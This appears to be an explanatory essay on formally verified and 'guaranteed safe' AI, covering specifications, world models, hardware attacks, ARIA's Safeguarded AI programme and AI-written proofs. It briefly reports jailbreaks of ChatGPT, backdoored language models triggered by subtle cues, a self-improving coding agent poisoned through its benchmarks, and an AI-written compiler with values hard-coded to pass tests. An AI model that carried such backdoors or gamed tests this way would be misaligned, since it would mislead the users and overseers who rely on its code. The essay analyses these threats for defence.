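Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Specifications go up to level 7, a complete statement of everything humans might want in every situation, which nobody has written. They mainly argue that testing alone belongs near the bottom. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

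### Faithful execution and good behaviour

Most of the proofs about AI software discussed so far concern the stack, the software and hardware that run a model. Let M_w(x) be the answer that a model with weights w should give to the input x. A proof or attestation about the stack can support the claim that a particular answer y is the right output of that model:

y = M_w(x)

The claim that the model behaves well is different:

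∀x, Safe(x, M_w(x))

Proofs about the stack that runs a model cannot show that the model's weights are good. Suppose a drug is safe up to 50 mg, and a model's weights lead it to recommend 500 mg. Even with a verified compiler, correct GPU kernels and a genuine attestation report, the patient would still be told to take 500 mg. Faithful execution is valuable, though, because it means that test results apply to the model people use. Otherwise, a company could have inspectors test a safe model and then serve an unsafe one.

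Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by deploying ordinary code instead of neural networks. They would train networks, have other AI tools translate what the networks had learned into code, and prove properties of that code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the method works for all numbers. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has a short specification and a short algorithm, and it is unclear whether a language model's knowledge of medicine has a short version of either.

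The gatekeeper is more promising for a large model because it needs a specification only for the actions it checks. A hospital could block any prescription above 50 mg without understanding how the model works, but this check would not protect a patient if the model recommended 40 mg of the wrong drug.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. An easily measured substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations and fail once a capable AI starts optimising for it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so even a perfect test of authenticity wouldn't establish whether it is misinformation.

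A reader correctly pointed out under Dickson's post that supporters had proposed much narrower specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. But a list of known pathogens doesn't include new ones, which are Dickson's main worry.

The problem gets harder when the AI's effects depend on people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to cover a range of human behaviour, as the tank's proof covers every rate of use between 2 and 5 litres. This works if the range includes everything people might do but is narrow enough that the proof can still establish something. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, defended the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A critic asked in the comments how anybody would model that psychology or write a specification that rules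 out exploiting it, and it is hard to see what a good answer would be.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the water tank has no lid, and a storm adds 6 litres a minute. People draw at most 5, so the tank eventually overflows even with the pump off. The proof is still valid, but the world model it relies on doesn't include rain.

Dickson compares this to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

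Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would mean simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

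An older objection is that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel making this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues reply convincingly that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede, however, that nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

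They also say that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is only about 37%. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and the rain in the tank example shows how easily people overlook things.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate enough world models must be possible. This isn't convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan. They argue more convincingly that all approaches to safety rely on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can criticise them.

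Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, and pointed out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is true of the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro's paper is more open to Dickson's criticism because it calls proof the only "absolutely trustable" source of information.

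### Physical attacks

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. The proofs assumed that the memory and processor worked as described, and the attackers made that assumption false.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that uses sensors to detect tampering and then erases its secret keys. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but list this as a problem for future research. They also admit that anyone with enough energy can destroy a device, and that automatic erasure gives attackers an easy way to disable it. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* recommends keeping the most important secrets on devices the user owns, such as a security key. This works for a password, but a 405-billion-weight model is too large for a device that a patient could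 carry.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, and says users of an internet chatbot have no way to tell. Dickson should have discussed attestation, which is meant to solve this problem. But attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and on the hardware resisting attack, so Dickson is right that strong guarantees would also require physical inspections.

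### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

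By 2026 much of the plan had changed. ARIA had intended to fund a team to train specialised AI to write proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they could probably soon do most of this anyway. ARIA cancelled the team's funding and moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as energy and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

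Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus instead on making society more resilient. The first priority is cybersecurity, where ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

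The programme's finished results so far are modest. ARIA's page highlights a project on drug supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, and is now working with industry on the next stage. The main toolkit is still in development, so it is too early to say whether it will work. But the change of direction supports the critics in one respect, because the programme has moved first towards software, where specifications are clearest and the world model is simplest. A commenter on Ammann's reply had already singled out software security as the part of the plan worth saving.

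### The falling cost of proof

ARIA's new plan depends on AI making proofs much cheaper. De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that cost was always the main obstacle to verified software. Few companies would pay for proofs on the scale of seL4's.

De Moura's best software example is zlib, a compression library in countless programs. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean, with little human guidance and no special tools. Claude then proved that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, at every compression level,

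decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is a useful theorem about real software, and de Moura writes that nobody expected it to be possible yet. But a program that never made the data smaller could also satisfy it. The theorem alone also doesn't show that other zlib programs can read the compressed files, so the project relied on the library's existing tests for that. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the first, was still in progress in February 2026.

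In mathematics, one person working with an AI agent formalised the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, in three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalisation took dozens of contributors more than a year. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the later project could draw on better libraries and knowledge of how the first was done. Still, after Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, little doubt remains that proofs are getting easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted this in 2023, when the best results they could cite covered 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected much less help with world models and specifications. So far both predictions look right.

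Code has become cheaper too. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile a working Linux system, but it has no proof of correctness, and de Moura reports that it contains values hard-coded to pass tests. Leroy's CompCert, a far smaller C compiler, consisted mostly of proofs. If AI reduces the cost of writing code faster than the cost of proving it correct, the share of software that is verified could fall even as the number of proofs grows.

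AI also makes it riskier to leave code unverified. *Smaller, Provable* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary trusted code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Those numbers are a supposition, but the bugs that AI models found in Lean's kernel suggest that AI does make flaws easier to find.

### When AI writes the stack

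Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a group at StrongDM, a security software company, where people write specifications and choose test scenarios but neither write nor review code.

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, call compromised language models Thompson's compiler attack "all over again", because later training can preserve a backdoor from an earlier stage. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) argues that such a model would be harder to expose than Thompson's compiler. An analyst can find a compiler's backdoor in its machine instructions, which follow fixed logic, but a model's backdoor would be spread across its weights and might act only in response to a subtle cue, such as a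 particular copyright notice. People might also mistake the bad code it writes for an ordinary AI error.

The closest parallel is a coding agent that writes its own next version. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that researchers contaminated such an agent through the benchmarks it used to improve itself. The agent then reliably wrote insecure code for fetching web pages, even in ordinary tasks. The paper warns that the root of trust in these systems will often no longer be human. This is evidence that the attack works on an experimental agent, but not that anyone has used it against Claude or another commercial model.

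*Beyond Trusting Trust* proposes using several models to check the code. This resembles Wheeler's double-compiling but lacks the exact match that makes his test so strong, because two uncompromised models will usually write different programs. The models may also have learned the same flawed coding patterns from the same public code.

### Does checking the output solve the problem?

A proof means no one has to trust the model. De Moura recommends having AI write both the code and a proof that the code meets its specification, then checking the proof with a small kernel. If the proof passes, a backdoor in the model doesn't matter, as long as the specification rules out what the backdoor does.

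Thompson's attack shows that a program can meet its specification and still contain a backdoor. Suppose the specification for a login program requires only that the correct password open the account. Thompson's doctored program satisfies this specification, even though it also accepts another password. To rule out the attack, the specification must also require that no other password open the account, and the proof must cover the executable, as it does for programs compiled with CakeML.

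Other omissions are harder to notice. In one of de Moura's examples, an AI rewrites an encryption library, and the new version passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker could measure the difference and learn about the key. A proof would catch this only if somebody had thought to require that the running time not depend on the key.

De Moura also wants the proof checker to be independent of the company that supplies the AI. One of Lean's own tools, the checker con-leche, is not clearly independent, because Claude wrote it. This also breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI mustn't write the checker. The defence is that Lean's official kernel, which people wrote, checked con-leche's proof.

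### Who checks the specification?

As AI takes over writing code and proofs, people mostly have to check the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to concentrate there, and ARIA is funding tools to find hidden assumptions and show users surprising cases that a specification allows. For the tank, such a tool might prompt the user to consider whether the level can rise while the pump is off.

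For some software, de Moura has a simpler solution, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. A few lines that multiply matrices in the textbook way could serve as the specification for a complicated GPU kernel. An AI would write the fast version and prove that the two are equivalent. (With floating-point numbers, the specification would also have to say how much rounding error to allow.)

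De Moura also suggests that AI could explain formal specifications in plain language to people who can't read them. This would help many more people take part, but if the model that wrote the code also writes the explanation, they would again have to trust that model. A compromised model could describe a weak specification as a strong one. Someone who can read the formal version, or at least an unrelated model, would have to check the explanation.

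Some disagreements about specifications are about values. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor reflects values, and that writing it formally makes those values visible but doesn't settle who should choose them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that, ideally, society would decide on acceptable risks through collective deliberation. Mathematicians can agree on a one-line definition of matrix multiplication in a minute, but doctors, patients and regulators would need much longer to agree on when a model's medical advice is too dangerous to give.
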